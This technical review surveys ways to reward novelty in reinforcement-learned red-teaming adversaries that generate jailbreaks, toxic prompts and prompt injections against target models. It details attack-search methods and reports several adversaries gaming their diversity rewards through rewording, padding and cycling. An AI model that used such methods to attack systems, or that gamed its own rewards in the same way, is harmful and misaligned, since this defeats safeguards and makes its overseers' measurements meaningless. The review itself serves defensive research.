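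The measurements favour the curious adversary in two ways. Its diversity scores come from the same two similarity measures that it was trained to reduce. They also cover all the successful attacks written during training, in samples of 100, so an adversary that writes near-copies at any given moment but moves to something new every few updates would score well. Measuring attacks from the whole of training is right for a developer who wants a list of failures, but it gives little evidence of whether the final adversary can still write varied attacks. Tava's measure tests this by sampling from one checkpoint at a time.

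### Randomness against memory

Hong and colleagues tested whether several simpler changes would work as well in the text-continuation task. Raising the KL weight made the attacks more varied but less successful, and no weight they tried matched the curious adversary in both variety and success.

Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities from which a model draws each token, also made attacks slightly more varied. But even at a temperature of 2.0, an adversary without novelty rewards produced less varied attacks than one with them did at 0.7, the temperature used in the main experiments.

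They then added the reward terms separately and in combination. The entropy bonus alone slightly raised success and the variety of embeddings but did not affect the variety of wording. Both novelty rewards increased variety, and all three terms together increased it most, with about the same success. The most convincing result is that the SelfBLEU reward also made the embeddings more varied, because the adversary was not being rewarded for that. The entropy weight hardly mattered below 1, but at 1 success dropped considerably.

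Hong and colleagues also tried the method against LLaMA2-7b-chat, a model that Meta had trained with human feedback to avoid toxic replies. Meta had reported a toxicity rate of 0% on a standard set of prompts. The small GPT-2 adversary found 196 prompts whose replies the same classifier scored as toxic, although some of the published examples look harmless. Sixteen people made 100 attempts in total, all of which failed.

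This shows that a search that takes little compute can find failures that a fixed set of prompts misses. It is weaker evidence that curiosity helps, since the researchers report no run against LLaMA2 without the novelty rewards. The comparison with people is weaker still. The instruction-following experiments generated 40,000 attacks each, and if this one did too, the adversary succeeded about once in 200 attempts. At that rate, 100 attempts would all fail about 60% of the time.

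### When the history gets long

There is a problem with averaging over every earlier attack. Suppose the adversary has written $t$ attacks, and a new attack $x$ has average similarity $\bar s$ to them. If the adversary then writes $x$ again, the average similarity for the copy is

$$\frac{t\bar s+1}{t+1}=\bar s+\frac{1-\bar s}{t+1}.$$

With 10,000 earlier attacks and $\bar s=0.2$, the copy's penalty is only 0.00008 higher than the original's. The adversary would have to repeat the attack 10,000 times to raise the penalty from 0.2 to 0.6. Hong and colleagues' text-continuation runs generated 100,000 attacks. *DiveR-CT* proves a general version of this result: when consecutive attacks are nearly identical, the novelty reward changes by at most about $2/(t+1)$. An adversary that finds an unusual attack can therefore keep earning a high novelty reward for near-copies of it.

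Averaging also reduces the advantage of a new kind of attack over a copy of an old one as the adversary finds more kinds. Suppose the history is spread evenly over $m$ kinds of attack, and that similarity is 1 within a kind and 0 between kinds. A copy of an old attack then has an average similarity of $1/m$, and a new kind has 0. The new attack therefore earns 0.25 more than the copy when 4 kinds are known, but only 0.01 more when 100 are known.

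The reason is geometric. If every embedding has length 1, the average cosine similarity to the history is the dot product of the new attack's vector with the mean of the old vectors. Two histories with the same mean therefore give the same penalties, however their attacks are arranged. The reward pushes the adversary away from that mean. Plots in DiveR-CT are consistent with this, as they show attacks from Hong and colleagues' method spreading mainly in one direction.

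DiveR-CT instead averages over the $k$ earlier attacks most similar to the new one, with $k=16$. In the example above, if the history holds at least 16 attacks of each kind, a copy has a similarity of 1 and a new kind has 0, however many kinds there are. An unusual attack also loses its novelty after 16 repetitions, because its 16 nearest neighbours are then all copies of it. Much like a count bonus, this bonus fades as the history fills up, but it fades first where the adversary has searched most.

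DiveR-CT compared three choices of $k$ at nearly equal success rates:

| Compared with | Success rate | Variety of wording | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All earlier attacks | 69% | 0.792 | 0.411 | 0.117 |
| 16 nearest | 69% | 0.834 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| Nearest one | 68% | 0.837 | 0.388 | 0.113 |

The Vendi score, computed here from embeddings, rises with the effective number of different attacks in a sample. Comparing each attack with the whole history gives the greatest mean distance, which this version maximizes, while comparing it with its 16 nearest neighbours gives the best Vendi score. But the average Vendi scores for the two differ by only 0.006, less than the reported variation across seeds (0.009 and 0.012). Switching to nearest neighbours made more difference when DiveR-CT applied it to Hong and colleagues' method. The Vendi score rose from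 0.083 to 0.102, though the two runs used different weights for success. Overall, the mathematical argument against averaging over the whole history is stronger than the experimental evidence.

The word-overlap reward does not flatten in this way. DiveR-CT explains that BLEU matches each word sequence with the earlier text that fits it best, so a single earlier copy lowers the reward. In a long search, however, the reward may partly penalise even new ideas, because after 100,000 attacks most ordinary two-word sequences have probably occurred already.

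Another remedy is a sliding window, which compares each attack only with the last $W$. One repetition then changes the average by up to $1/W$, however long the search has run. But an old attack counts as new again once it has left the window. The adversary can write attacks from A until they stop earning a novelty reward, switch to B, and return to A when the window no longer contains attacks from A. *PIPETTE* avoids this cycling by summarizing past attacks as a dictionary of strategies. It updates the dictionary during the search but keeps the earlier records, so returning to an old strategy earns almost no novelty reward.

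### Seeing the earlier attempts

In the methods described so far, only the reward uses the record of earlier attacks. The adversary doesn't see what it wrote before, so it has to learn from changes in the reward that some attacks are no longer novel. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, show the adversary its earlier attempts. They also split the search into two problems, choosing what to make the target do and finding an attack that makes it do that.

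For the first problem, a language model writes a large number of goals or converts examples from an existing dataset into goals. Each goal has its own success rule, which is a yes-or-no question about the target's reply. Another language model gives the probability that the answer is yes. Separate rules are particularly important for prompt injection, because no general classifier can tell whether a reply followed an instruction it should have ignored, since that depends on what the user asked for.

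The adversary then receives a goal and an example of an attack, usually an ineffective one. It makes several attempts in a row, and after each one it learns whether the attack worked and whether it was too similar to earlier attempts. The reward is a product:

$$R=R_{\text{success}}\times R_{\text{example}}\times R_{\text{diversity}}\times R_{\text{length}}.$$

The reward multiplies its terms, so the adversary can't make up for a failed attack by being original. $R_{\text{example}}$ applies only to the first attempt and rewards resemblance to the example. This still promotes variety, because the examples differ from goal to goal and staying near them makes attacks on different goals differ too. $R_{\text{diversity}}$ applies to the later attempts and is based on one minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt. $R_{\text{length}}$ penalises long attacks, since the adversary could otherwise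 look original by adding arbitrary text.

The diversity term is a nearest-neighbour memory with $k=1$ that covers only the current sequence, which has five attempts in training. Because the memory doesn't carry over from one goal to the next, the term can't flatten as training goes on, but it also doesn't stop the adversary from learning five tricks and reusing them for every goal.

Since the attempts in a sequence share a goal, part of their similarity comes from the topic. Beutel and colleagues therefore also tried removing the topic from the embeddings. They subtract from each attack's embedding its projection onto the space spanned by the embeddings of all the example attacks in the batch. If the examples spanned only the first coordinate, an attack at $(0.6,0.8)$ would become $(0,0.8)$. The remainder is meant to represent the attack's style. This approach is reasonable, since Song and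 colleagues later found that similarity depended far more on the request than on the strategy.

The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the adversaries were about the size of GPT-3.5. In the main comparison they tried to elicit unsafe content for 654 goals outside the training set, with ten attempts per goal and three training runs per method:

| Method | Diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
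| Prompting with one example, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Success-only reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity rewards | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Goals and examples, single attempt | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Goals and examples, several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, with topic removed | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The goals and examples account for much of the gain over success-only training, and the diversity reward adds more. The drop in success is fairly small, and it disappears when counting only the best of the ten attempts for each goal, because success-only training and the several-attempt method then both reach 100%.

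A curiosity method tuned for this test might have done better than the one in the table. The success rate reported for curiosity has a spread of 42 percentage points, so at least one of the three runs must have gone badly. Beutel and colleagues used the weights that Hong and colleagues had recommended for different models, and replaced the full history with a window of ten batches. The adversary also had to make ten attempts in a row without having trained on sequences, and its success fell after the first attempt. Still, Beutel and colleagues looked at its attacks and found them fairly uniform, so the low diversity is probably not just an artefact of the measure.

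The separate success rules worked less well than the table suggests, because its success rates come from a general moderation classifier. By the goals' own rules, the single-attempt adversary succeeded 15% of the time and the several-attempt adversaries only 3%. They mostly got the target to say something unsafe, but not what the goal specified. When Beutel and colleagues tested the parts separately, with one run each, the success rules alone added little variety and the reward for staying near the example added much more.

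The method did better on this point in prompt injection, where the goal's own rule was the only measure of success. Success rose from 2% with prompting to 32% with a single attempt and 42% with several. The trained methods had almost the same overall diversity, at 0.20 or 0.21. Removing the topic raised style diversity from 0.50 to 0.62 and lowered success to 35%, but the runs varied enough that these differences are uncertain.

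### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Later methods still reward novelty, but they compare the adversary's attacks with different sets of attacks. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) rewards differences within groups of current attacks during an early warm-up and exploration stage. It argues that strict demands for success at the start trap the adversary in a local optimum. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) compares new successes with a pool of earlier successful attacks, using the same two similarity measures as Hong and colleagues. It applies an exponential penalty, $e^{ks}-1$ with $k=\ln(11/6)$, to each similarity $s$. The penalty curves only slightly; it is 0.35 at a similarity of 0.5 and 0.83 for an exact copy. The cosine part is still an average over the whole pool, so it should flatten too, though more slowly, because failed attacks don't enter the pool.

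In RedRFT, Zheng and colleagues reward attacks in regions with few earlier attacks. The reward for a new attack $x$ is $-\ln\rho(x)$, where $\rho(x)$ is the density of earlier attacks around $x$, estimated from its nearest neighbours. This method beat both the curiosity method and DiveR-CT by a large margin on a score combining toxicity and diversity. However, the diversity in that score is the same quantity that the method maximises. Both the adversary and the target were also GPT-2 models, so the result is limited evidence about larger systems.

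A novelty reward for a whole attack arrives only when the attack is complete. *CALM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards the adversary for each token as it is generated. The bonus depends on how well a small network can predict the output of another network with fixed random weights. The small network's error shrinks as it trains on similar tokens, so a large error means that the token lies in a region of the embedding space the adversary has rarely visited. *CALM* multiplies the errors of two such predictors, one that keeps learning throughout and one that is reset after every batch, so the bonus is largest for tokens that are rare both in the search so far and in the current batch.

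CALM did far better than the curiosity method at getting models to write toxic statements about US senators, and the researchers report that adding the sentence-level novelty reward made plain reinforcement learning worse at this task. However, this comparison measured success, as judged by a list of offensive words. When RedRFT ran token-level and sentence-level bonuses on shared code, they performed about equally well. The advantage of token-level bonuses may therefore depend on the task.

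The warning that novelty can hurt also applies to a larger adversary. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) started from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B and added a diversity reward in some runs. The resulting adversary was sometimes both more varied and more successful on goals unlike those in training, but in other cases training collapsed and left a very poor adversary. Without the reward, the best trained adversaries' successful attacks were slightly less varied than the untrained model's, although among the trained adversaries, the more successful ones also tended to be more varied.

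OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-Red, which has many targets and whose published description includes no reward for novelty. In early experiments with a single target, the adversary often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Adding targets that resisted different kinds of attack encouraged it to look for each one's weakness. In the toy example, if one target falls mostly to A and another mostly to B, even a success-only reward favours using both, provided the adversary can tell the targets apart. GPT-Red can do this by querying a target before it submits its final attack.

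OpenAI trained an early version of the adversary against nine frozen targets and replayed the successful attacks on each target against the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, so the adversary had adapted to its targets. The test doesn't establish how varied the attacks on any one target are, and for that OpenAI relies on its researchers' impression that repeated attempts in the same scenario differed strongly.

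Another group of methods rewards something other than general text distance. PIPETTE found that adversaries could earn distance-based rewards by rewording a few strategies, so it rewards strategies missing from its dictionary. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) likewise argues that rewarding distance between embeddings need not produce different styles of attack or categories of risk, and it directly rewards the kinds of variety testers want.

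## Deciding when two attacks are different

A novelty reward encourages any difference that its distance measure detects. If the measure closely tracks the kind of failure, an adversary stuck in one family of attacks has to leave that family to get the reward. Otherwise, it can stay there and get the reward by changing something else. Researchers have tried measures ranging from counting shared words to learning a dictionary of strategies, but with all of them the adversary can still find a way to get the reward without leaving its family.

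### Shared word sequences

BLEU, the measure behind SelfBLEU, matches word sequences exactly, so trivial changes can make it score near-identical sentences as different. "The red car stopped" and "The RED car STOPPED" share no sequence of two or more words unless the program ignores capitalization.

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, found that a trained adversary exploits this. Their adversary, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, writes instructions to plant in material that an AI agent reads. When they trained it on success alone, it tended to reuse one pattern for every goal, though the pattern varied with the random seed. They then added a reward for low similarity and tried several measures of similarity in turn. The scores below are similarities, so a lower score means more variety. The model judge, GPT-4o-mini, decides whether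 two attacks use the same strategy.

| Similarity measure in the reward | BLEU | Embedding | Model judge | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Embedding | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Model judge | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
| BLEU and embedding | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |

The BLEU reward almost eliminated shared word sequences without reducing attack success. But when the researchers read the attacks, they found that the adversary had kept the same strategy while varying letter case and wording. Embedding similarity even rose slightly.

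Song and colleagues also tried word overlap in place of embedding distance in one part of their reward. With SelfBLEU, success fell from 67% to 51% of 150 test attacks, and the attacks' embeddings were about as varied as before. With another word-overlap measure, success fell to 61%. Each figure comes from one training run, so the size of each drop is uncertain.

Hong and colleagues used a much smaller adversary, and the SelfBLEU reward made its embeddings more varied too. Larger models may be better at rewording an attack without changing anything else about it.

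### Distance between embeddings

An embedding should change little when only the wording changes, so a reward for different embeddings is harder to earn with synonyms. However, an embedding represents the whole text, including parts that contribute nothing to the attack. Wen and colleagues' adversary, trained with this reward, learned to put an irrelevant question in front of the same core attack.

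A simplified calculation shows why padding works. Suppose the core of an attack contributes a vector of length 1 to its embedding, and the padding contributes a vector of length $w$ that is perpendicular both to the core and to the padding of other attacks. Two attacks with the same core then have similarity

$$\frac{1}{1+w^2}.$$

Without padding, the similarity is 1. It falls to 0.5 if the padding contributes as much as the core, and to 0.2 if it contributes twice as much. Real embeddings don't combine this simply, but the measured scores are consistent with padding lowering similarity. When the reward combined BLEU and embedding distance, the average similarity between attacks fell to 0.18, below the 0.27 between the goals alone, so much of the variety must have come from added text.

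The padding also misled the model judge, even though the adversary hadn't trained on that judge's verdicts. The judge labelled 96% of pairs as the same strategy without a diversity reward but only 1% with the embedding reward, although the researchers found the same underlying strategy when they read the attacks themselves.

Such errors are hard to measure for attacks because there is no agreed list of which attacks are really different. Mathematics allows a cleaner test because people can decide whether two correct solutions take the same approach. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, collected human judgements on 80 pairs of solutions and then lightly reworded solutions without changing the approach. Both word overlap and embedding distance placed reworded solutions with the same approach further apart than original solutions with different approaches.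 Shared wording also hid real differences in approach, since correct solutions to the same problem typically had about 61% of their words in common.

These measures usually gave a higher score to a set of solutions with two approaches than to a set with one. They were much worse at distinguishing three approaches from two, or four from three, which is the comparison a search needs once it has found a few kinds of failure.

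Lee and colleagues also counted the distinct approaches a model used before and after training. In 16 correct solutions, a 7-billion-parameter model used 1.96 approaches on average before training and 1.76 after ordinary GRPO. When trained with one of three published diversity rewards, based on embeddings, word overlap or distinct equations, it used 1.51 to 1.57. A 3-billion-parameter model used slightly more approaches with the embedding and equation rewards than with GRPO alone, but fewer with the word-overlap reward.

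### Taking the goal out of the embedding

Embedding distance has a further problem when the attacks serve different goals, since Song and colleagues found that similarity depends mostly on the goal. Their averages follow this pattern for both embedding models they tried and for strategies from two published collections, five from one and nine from the other:

| Strategies | Embedding model | Same goal and strategy | Only strategy differs | Only goal differs |
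|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First collection | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.717 | 0.649 | 0.347 |
| First collection | text-embedding-3-large | 0.684 | 0.595 | 0.401 |
| Second collection | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.705 | 0.607 | 0.392 |
| Second collection | text-embedding-3-large | 0.682 | 0.553 | 0.388 |

In the top row, changing the goal lowers similarity by 0.370, while changing the strategy lowers it by only 0.068. In the other rows, changing the goal has between two and just over three times the effect of changing the strategy. An adversary that chooses its own goals can exploit this by reusing one strategy on different topics.

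Comparing only attacks on the same goal avoids this problem, but most of the distance between prompts still comes from something other than the strategy. In the top row, prompts with the same goal and strategy already have a distance of 0.283, about four times what a change of strategy adds.

To remove the goal, Song and colleagues use a method that Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduced in *LEACE*. It changes the embeddings as little as possible while giving the attacks on every goal the same average embedding. If the program knows each attack's goal, the calculation is simple. It predicts the embedding from the goal by linear regression and keeps only what the regression leaves over, plus a constant. For an attack $x$ on goal $g$, this gives

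$$x' = x - m_g + m,$$

where $m_g$ is the average embedding of attacks on that goal and $m$ is the average over all attacks.

For example, suppose trick P produces the embedding $(3,1)$ on one goal and $(-3,1)$ on another, while trick Q produces $(3,-1)$ and $(-3,-1)$ on the same two goals. Before the correction, the P and Q attacks on the same goal have a cosine similarity of 0.8, while the two P attacks have a similarity of −0.8. The goal averages are $(3,0)$ and $(-3,0)$, and the overall average is zero. Subtracting each goal's average turns both P attacks into $(0,1)$ and both Q attacks into $(0,-1)$, so the similarity is now 1 between attacks that use the same trick and −1 between attacks that use different tricks.

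During training, Song and colleagues use a projection that removes the directions in which the goal averages differ. They first fit it to ten attacks on each of 104 goals held out of training. Every 20 updates, they replace it with one fitted to up to 500 current attacks, two per goal. An average of two attacks also reflects the strategies those two happened to use, so the projection may remove some of the strategy along with the goal.

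A theorem from He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, makes this worry more precise. Suppose we erase one of two statistically associated yes-or-no labels from the whole dataset. Then either the embeddings lose all linear information about the other label, or the erased label remains partly predictable among examples that share the other label. The experiments use images, but the theorem is general. If an adversary uses role play mainly for certain goals, erasing the goal from the embeddings must either weaken their information about role play or leave some information about the goal. He and colleagues also note that the guarantee covers only the data used to fit the eraser, and that nonlinear methods may still recover the erased information.

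Even so, the correction changes which adversaries look diverse. On one benchmark, the earlier adversary ADV-LLM had an average distance of 0.305 on a scale from 0 to 1. After Song and colleagues removed the goal, the distance was 0.004, so nearly all its variety had come from the requests it was given. Jailbreak-R1 scored higher than their own adversary before the correction (0.406 against 0.372) and much lower after it (0.193 against 0.363). The corrected score favours their adversary because it was trained on a corrected distance, although they used a different embedding model for the test.

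Their reward uses the corrected embeddings $v_i$ in two ways. One compares an attack with the most similar other attack in its group:

$$R_i^{\text{local}}=1-\max_{j\neq i}\cos(v_i,v_j).$$

The other measure is one minus the average similarity to the 16 nearest attacks from earlier updates. Both measures apply only to attacks that already work well enough. Song and colleagues empty the store of earlier attacks each time they change the projection, because vectors from different projections aren't comparable. A pattern the adversary has overused can therefore count as new again after at most 20 updates, unless it is also common in the current group.

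In one comparison, training without goal removal lowered the variety of attacks on the same goal from 0.259 to 0.220, while success rose from 67% to 71%. Goal removal stops an adversary from earning novelty rewards by changing the topic. The adversary can still earn them by padding an attack with questions unrelated to the goal, because these remain in the corrected embedding.

### Rewarding rare strategies

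A program can use a language model to identify an attack's strategy instead of measuring distance. Song and colleagues do this with a fixed list of seven strategies, including gradual escalation, role play and appeals to authority or emotion. GPT-4.1-mini labels each turn of an attack, and a turn can have several labels or none. For every label, the model must quote at least 15 characters from that turn, and the program discards any label whose quotation doesn't appear there. This check removes about 1% of the labels.

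Let $p_{i,k}$ be strategy $k$'s share of all the labels in attack $i$, and let $\bar p_k$ be the average share of that strategy over the group's sufficiently successful attacks. The reward is

$$R_i^{\text{strat}}=-\sum_k p_{i,k}\log\bar p_k+\alpha\sum_k p_{i,k}\log p_{i,k},\qquad \alpha=0.3.$$

The first sum is large when the attack uses strategies that are rare in its group. The second sum is zero when the attack uses a single strategy and negative when it mixes several.

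For example, in a group of four successful attacks, two might use only strategy A, one only strategy B, and one each strategy in half of its turns. The average shares are then 62.5% for A and 37.5% for B. The attacks with only A each get $-\log 0.625=0.47$, and the attack with only B gets $-\log 0.375=0.98$. The first sum would give the mixed attack 0.73, but the second reduces this to 0.52. The group's average is 0.61, so after standardisation only the attack with only B has a positive score. With $\alpha=1$, the mixed attack would get just 0.03, much less than the 0.47 for an attack with only A.

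If $\alpha$ is zero, the group's average reward equals the entropy of its mix of strategies. The reward is then an entropy bonus over strategies instead of tokens, so rewording the same trick doesn't increase it. But like other entropy bonuses, it doesn't track which strategies were tried before. It also works only if the group already has some variety. If every attack in the group uses only A, they all earn zero and the reward gives no incentive to try B.

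An adversary can also earn this reward by adding a strategy that doesn't help the attack. Suppose all four attacks use A in each of their five turns, and one also includes a sentence of B in a single turn. B then makes up a sixth of that attack's labels and about 4% of the group's average. That attack earns 0.43, while the others earn 0.04 each, even if the added sentence had no effect on the target. The required quotation shows that the sentence exists, but not that it helped. Song and colleagues consider it an advantage that the adversary can add a neglected strategy without giving up one that works. This is reasonable if combinations expose new failures, but the reward doesn't depend on whether they do.

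Their adversary probably did more than make superficial changes to the same attacks. They labelled its successful attacks using a separate dictionary of 397 strategies and found more distinct strategies than in the same number of successful attacks from other adversaries.

The results of Lee and colleagues suggest caution about using any model's judgement as a reward. Their judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with the human labels on 85% of pairs of mathematics solutions, while the human annotators agreed with each other on 80%, so it was accurate enough for measurement. But when they used a judge's diversity score as a training reward, the model being trained learned to exploit the judge's preferences and did not broaden its approaches.

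A fixed list also can't incorporate strategies discovered later, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. An attack of a new kind gets either no label, and so no strategy reward, or the label of the closest existing strategy. At most 1.17% of attacks in their main run had no label. That could be because the list is nearly complete, or because its seven categories are so broad that almost any attack fits one of them.

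### Learning a dictionary of strategies

*PIPETTE* replaces the fixed list with one that the program learns from the attacks. Whenever an attack succeeds, a small language model writes one or more records of how it worked. Each record has a short name, the relevant passage and an explanation that leaves out the details of the task. Omitting these details keeps names, addresses and other specifics from dominating the embedding, much as goal removal does.

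The program then embeds each explanation as a vector $x_j$ and looks for a small set of components that can be combined to reproduce all of them. If the components are the columns of a matrix $D$, and $c_j$ lists how much of each component explanation $j$ uses, the problem is

$$\min_{D,\,c_1,\dots,c_N}\ \sum_{j}\left(\tfrac12\|x_j-Dc_j\|^2+\mu\|c_j\|_1\right).$$

The first term measures the error in reproducing the explanation. The second adds up the absolute values of the entries in $c_j$, which pushes most of them to zero, so each explanation uses only a few components. Limiting the length of each column of $D$ prevents the entries of $c_j$ from being made small just by scaling up $D$. The experiments use 32 components. A language model names and describes each one based on the records that best reproduce it.

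To check a new attack, the program writes its records, finds the five components that contribute most to each, and passes their descriptions to another language model, the grader. The grader rates from 1 to 5 how completely these components explain the attack. Rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averaging over the records gives the *explainability score*, $\mathrm{ES}$. The reward for covering new strategies is

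$$r_{\text{cov}}=s\,(1-\mathrm{ES}),$$

where $s$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. A successful attack that the dictionary fully explains earns nothing, and one that it can't explain at all earns 1.

The reconstruction error measures how poorly the dictionary fits, but it can be low even for an unfamiliar explanation, because the program can often approximate one in an embedding space by combining loosely related components. The grader is supposed to detect that these components don't describe the attack.

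The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 updates. If it kept the first version, the adversary could find one strategy missing from it and earn the reward for repeating that strategy until the end of training. Even with rebuilding, a new strategy can earn the reward for up to 1,800 attacks, because each update uses 72. Each rebuild keeps the earlier records, which stops the adversary from cycling back to old strategies. It adds new records only from attacks with scores below 0.5. Without this filter, thousands of copies of a common strategy would dominate the reconstruction error, and the components would mostly describe that strategy.

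This reward is harder to earn by rewording, since a reworded attack should produce much the same explanation. But an attack can still earn part of it by adding a new mechanism that has no effect. Suppose a familiar mechanism causes the failure, and the grader rates its record 5 and the new mechanism's record 1. The average score is then 0.5, and the attack earns half of the maximum reward. To keep copies out, the dictionary admits only attacks that score below 0.5, so this attack wouldn't enter it and could keep earning the same amount.

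Some evidence suggests that the dictionary widens the search. *PIPETTE* compares its adversary with that of Wen and colleagues and with PISmith, which uses an entropy bonus. For each adversary, the program built dictionaries from all the successful attacks found so far, and the grader rated how well those dictionaries explained a separately published set of attacks. Here a high score is good, because it means that the search has already found strategies like those in the unseen attacks. For the adversary of Wen and colleagues, the score levelled off near 0.20 when the target was Qwen3-4B and near 0.35 when it was the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. PISmith's score stalled or declined after the first 50 updates. *PIPETTE*'s adversary reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-3.1.

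PISmith's falling score is a reason to be careful with these figures. A collection that only grows can't lose a strategy, so the fall must come from how the score is measured. *PIPETTE* suggests that repeated strategies may have come to make up most of the dictionary. If so, the same effect could lower the score of Wen and colleagues' adversary, and part of the gap would reflect how often each adversary repeated itself instead of how many strategies it found. The unseen attacks also all come from one published method.

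The grader is the larger uncertainty. *PIPETTE* acknowledges that nobody has compared the grader's ratings with human labels. The adversary was also trained on a reward from the same kind of grader that later measured its success. Direct exploitation is less likely when the grader scores other people's attacks, because the adversary didn't write those texts. But if the grader tends to accept vague component descriptions, a wide-ranging dictionary could score well without containing the right strategies.

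### How fine the categories should be

Each of these methods also needs a threshold for how different two attacks must be to count as separate. Suppose a list of strategies splits family A into ten versions but leaves B, C and D whole, so that ten of its 13 categories belong to A. If each version succeeds 60% of the time, the adversary needs fewer than two attempts on average to succeed in a new category of A, compared with 20 for D. An adversary rewarded for each new category would work through the trivial variations of A before it found D's failure.

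If the list is too coarse, the adversary may never look for D. Suppose A and D share a category. Once A succeeds, the category counts as found, and the reward gives the adversary no incentive to try D, even though D exposes a different failure.

The experiments don't show which list length is best. Song and colleagues trained with lists of 7, 10 and 20 strategies and got success rates of 67%, 59% and 71%. The variety of attacks was about the same for the two shorter lists and lower for the longest one. Each length was tested in only one run, so the differences in success rate could easily be due to chance.

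The size of the strategy list can also change which of two attack methods counts as more diverse. Song and colleagues counted the distinct strategies in each conversation, first with their dictionary of 397 and then with coarser versions that merged similar entries. With all 397, their adversary averaged 3.07 strategies per conversation and a competing method, TROJail, averaged 2.91. With 30 categories, TROJail averaged more, at 2.21 against 2.07.

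Attacks that look different can also depend on the same weakness. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery studied the internal activations of language models under several classes of attack. They extracted a direction in activation space from a single class and used it to make dissimilar classes less effective. They conclude that different attacks may exploit a common internal mechanism. If so, even a perfect list of strategies could have more entries than there are failures for a developer to fix.

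For a developer, the most useful definition is probably that two attacks belong to the same kind if training the target to resist one also makes it resist the other. The four-family example assumed this kind of boundary. But checking whether two attacks meet this definition means retraining the target, which is far too slow to do for every attack an adversary writes. *PIPETTE* retrains its targets only after the search has finished, so during the search its reward still depends on written descriptions of the attacks.

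## Weighing novelty against success

Designers of any adversarial search that rewards novelty must decide how much to reward it relative to success. The adversary keeps repeating an attack that already works if the novelty reward is too small, and writes unusual attacks that fail if it is too large. Researchers have combined the two aims in four main ways: adding the two rewards, rewarding novelty only when an attack succeeds, requiring a minimum level of success and rewarding novelty beyond that, and training for the two aims in separate stages.

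### Sums and gates

Curiosity-driven red teaming adds the rewards with fixed weights. If $n_k$ is the novelty of family $k$ and $w$ is the weight on novelty, an attack from that family earns on average

$$R_k=q_k+w\,n_k.$$

Suppose the adversary has used A so often that its novelty is 0, while B, C and D are untried and have novelty 1. A scores 0.6 and D scores $0.05+w$, so D scores higher than A when $w$ exceeds 0.55.

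A *gate* pays for novelty only when the attack succeeds, which changes the average to

$$R_k=q_k\,(1+w\,n_k).$$

D now earns $0.05(1+w)$ and overtakes A only if $w$ exceeds 11. Here are the thresholds for all three families:

| Weight above which a new family earns more than A | B | C | D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sum | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Gate | 0.2 | 1 | 11 |

While B, C and D are equally new, B earns the most under either rule. The thresholds for C and D matter once B has become familiar too. With a sum and $w=0.6$, the adversary moves from A to B, then to C and then to D. With a gate and the same weight, it tries B and then returns to A, because C earns only 0.48.

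With the sum, the adversary reaches D because all of D's attacks are rewarded, including the 95% that fail. But the sum would give almost as much reward to a fifth family that never succeeds, and there are many more ways to write a useless attack than a useful one. A gate gives no reward for useless attacks, but it also gives the adversary little reason to persist with a family that rarely works.

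The two rules also respond differently to a stronger target. Suppose retraining halves all four success rates. Under a sum, the thresholds depend on differences between success rates, so they halve too, and D now overtakes A at 0.275. Under a gate, the thresholds depend on ratios and stay the same. If the rewards are summed, a weight that suits one target can therefore be far too high for a more robust one. *DiveR-CT* found this pattern with the curiosity method at its default weights. Against Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the attacks stayed varied, but their success rate dropped sharply.

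### Success as a requirement

*DiveR-CT* replaces the fixed weight with a constraint. The adversary maximises novelty, with a small entropy bonus and KL penalty, while keeping the average toxicity score of the target's replies at or above a threshold. The paper argues that a reply scoring 0.96 is hardly a worse failure than one scoring 0.83, and that the classifier isn't accurate enough to rank them anyway, so raising scores beyond the threshold doesn't justify any loss of variety.

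Let $N$ be the average novelty reward, $\bar s$ the average toxicity score and $d$ the required level. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \left[N+\lambda(\bar s-d)\right].$$

The *multiplier* $\lambda$ acts as the weight on success. After each batch of attacks, the program updates it by

$$\lambda\leftarrow\min\left(\lambda\,e^{0.2\,\lambda\,(d-\bar s)},\ 10\right).$$

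If the requirement is 0.7, the batch averages 0.5 and the multiplier is 5, the multiplier rises to about 6.1. If the batch averages 0.9, it falls to about 4.1. So the weight on success grows when attacks fail too often and shrinks when they succeed more than they need to. (The experiments also give the update some momentum, which this example leaves out.)

The novelty reward adapts as well, because the nearest neighbours it uses change as the adversary fills up one region and moves to another.

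In the four-family example, suppose A and B are familiar, C and D are new, and the required success rate is 0.45. The best policy splits its attacks equally between A and C. This split is optimal for the adversary only if A and C earn the same reward, so $0.6\lambda=1+0.3\lambda$ and the multiplier $\lambda$ is about 3.3. Below that value, the adversary uses only C, so success falls to 0.3 and the multiplier rises. Above it, the adversary uses only A, so success rises to 0.6 and the multiplier falls. The adversary therefore alternates between A and C, whereas with a fixed weight it would normally stay with one of them until the novelty scores changed.

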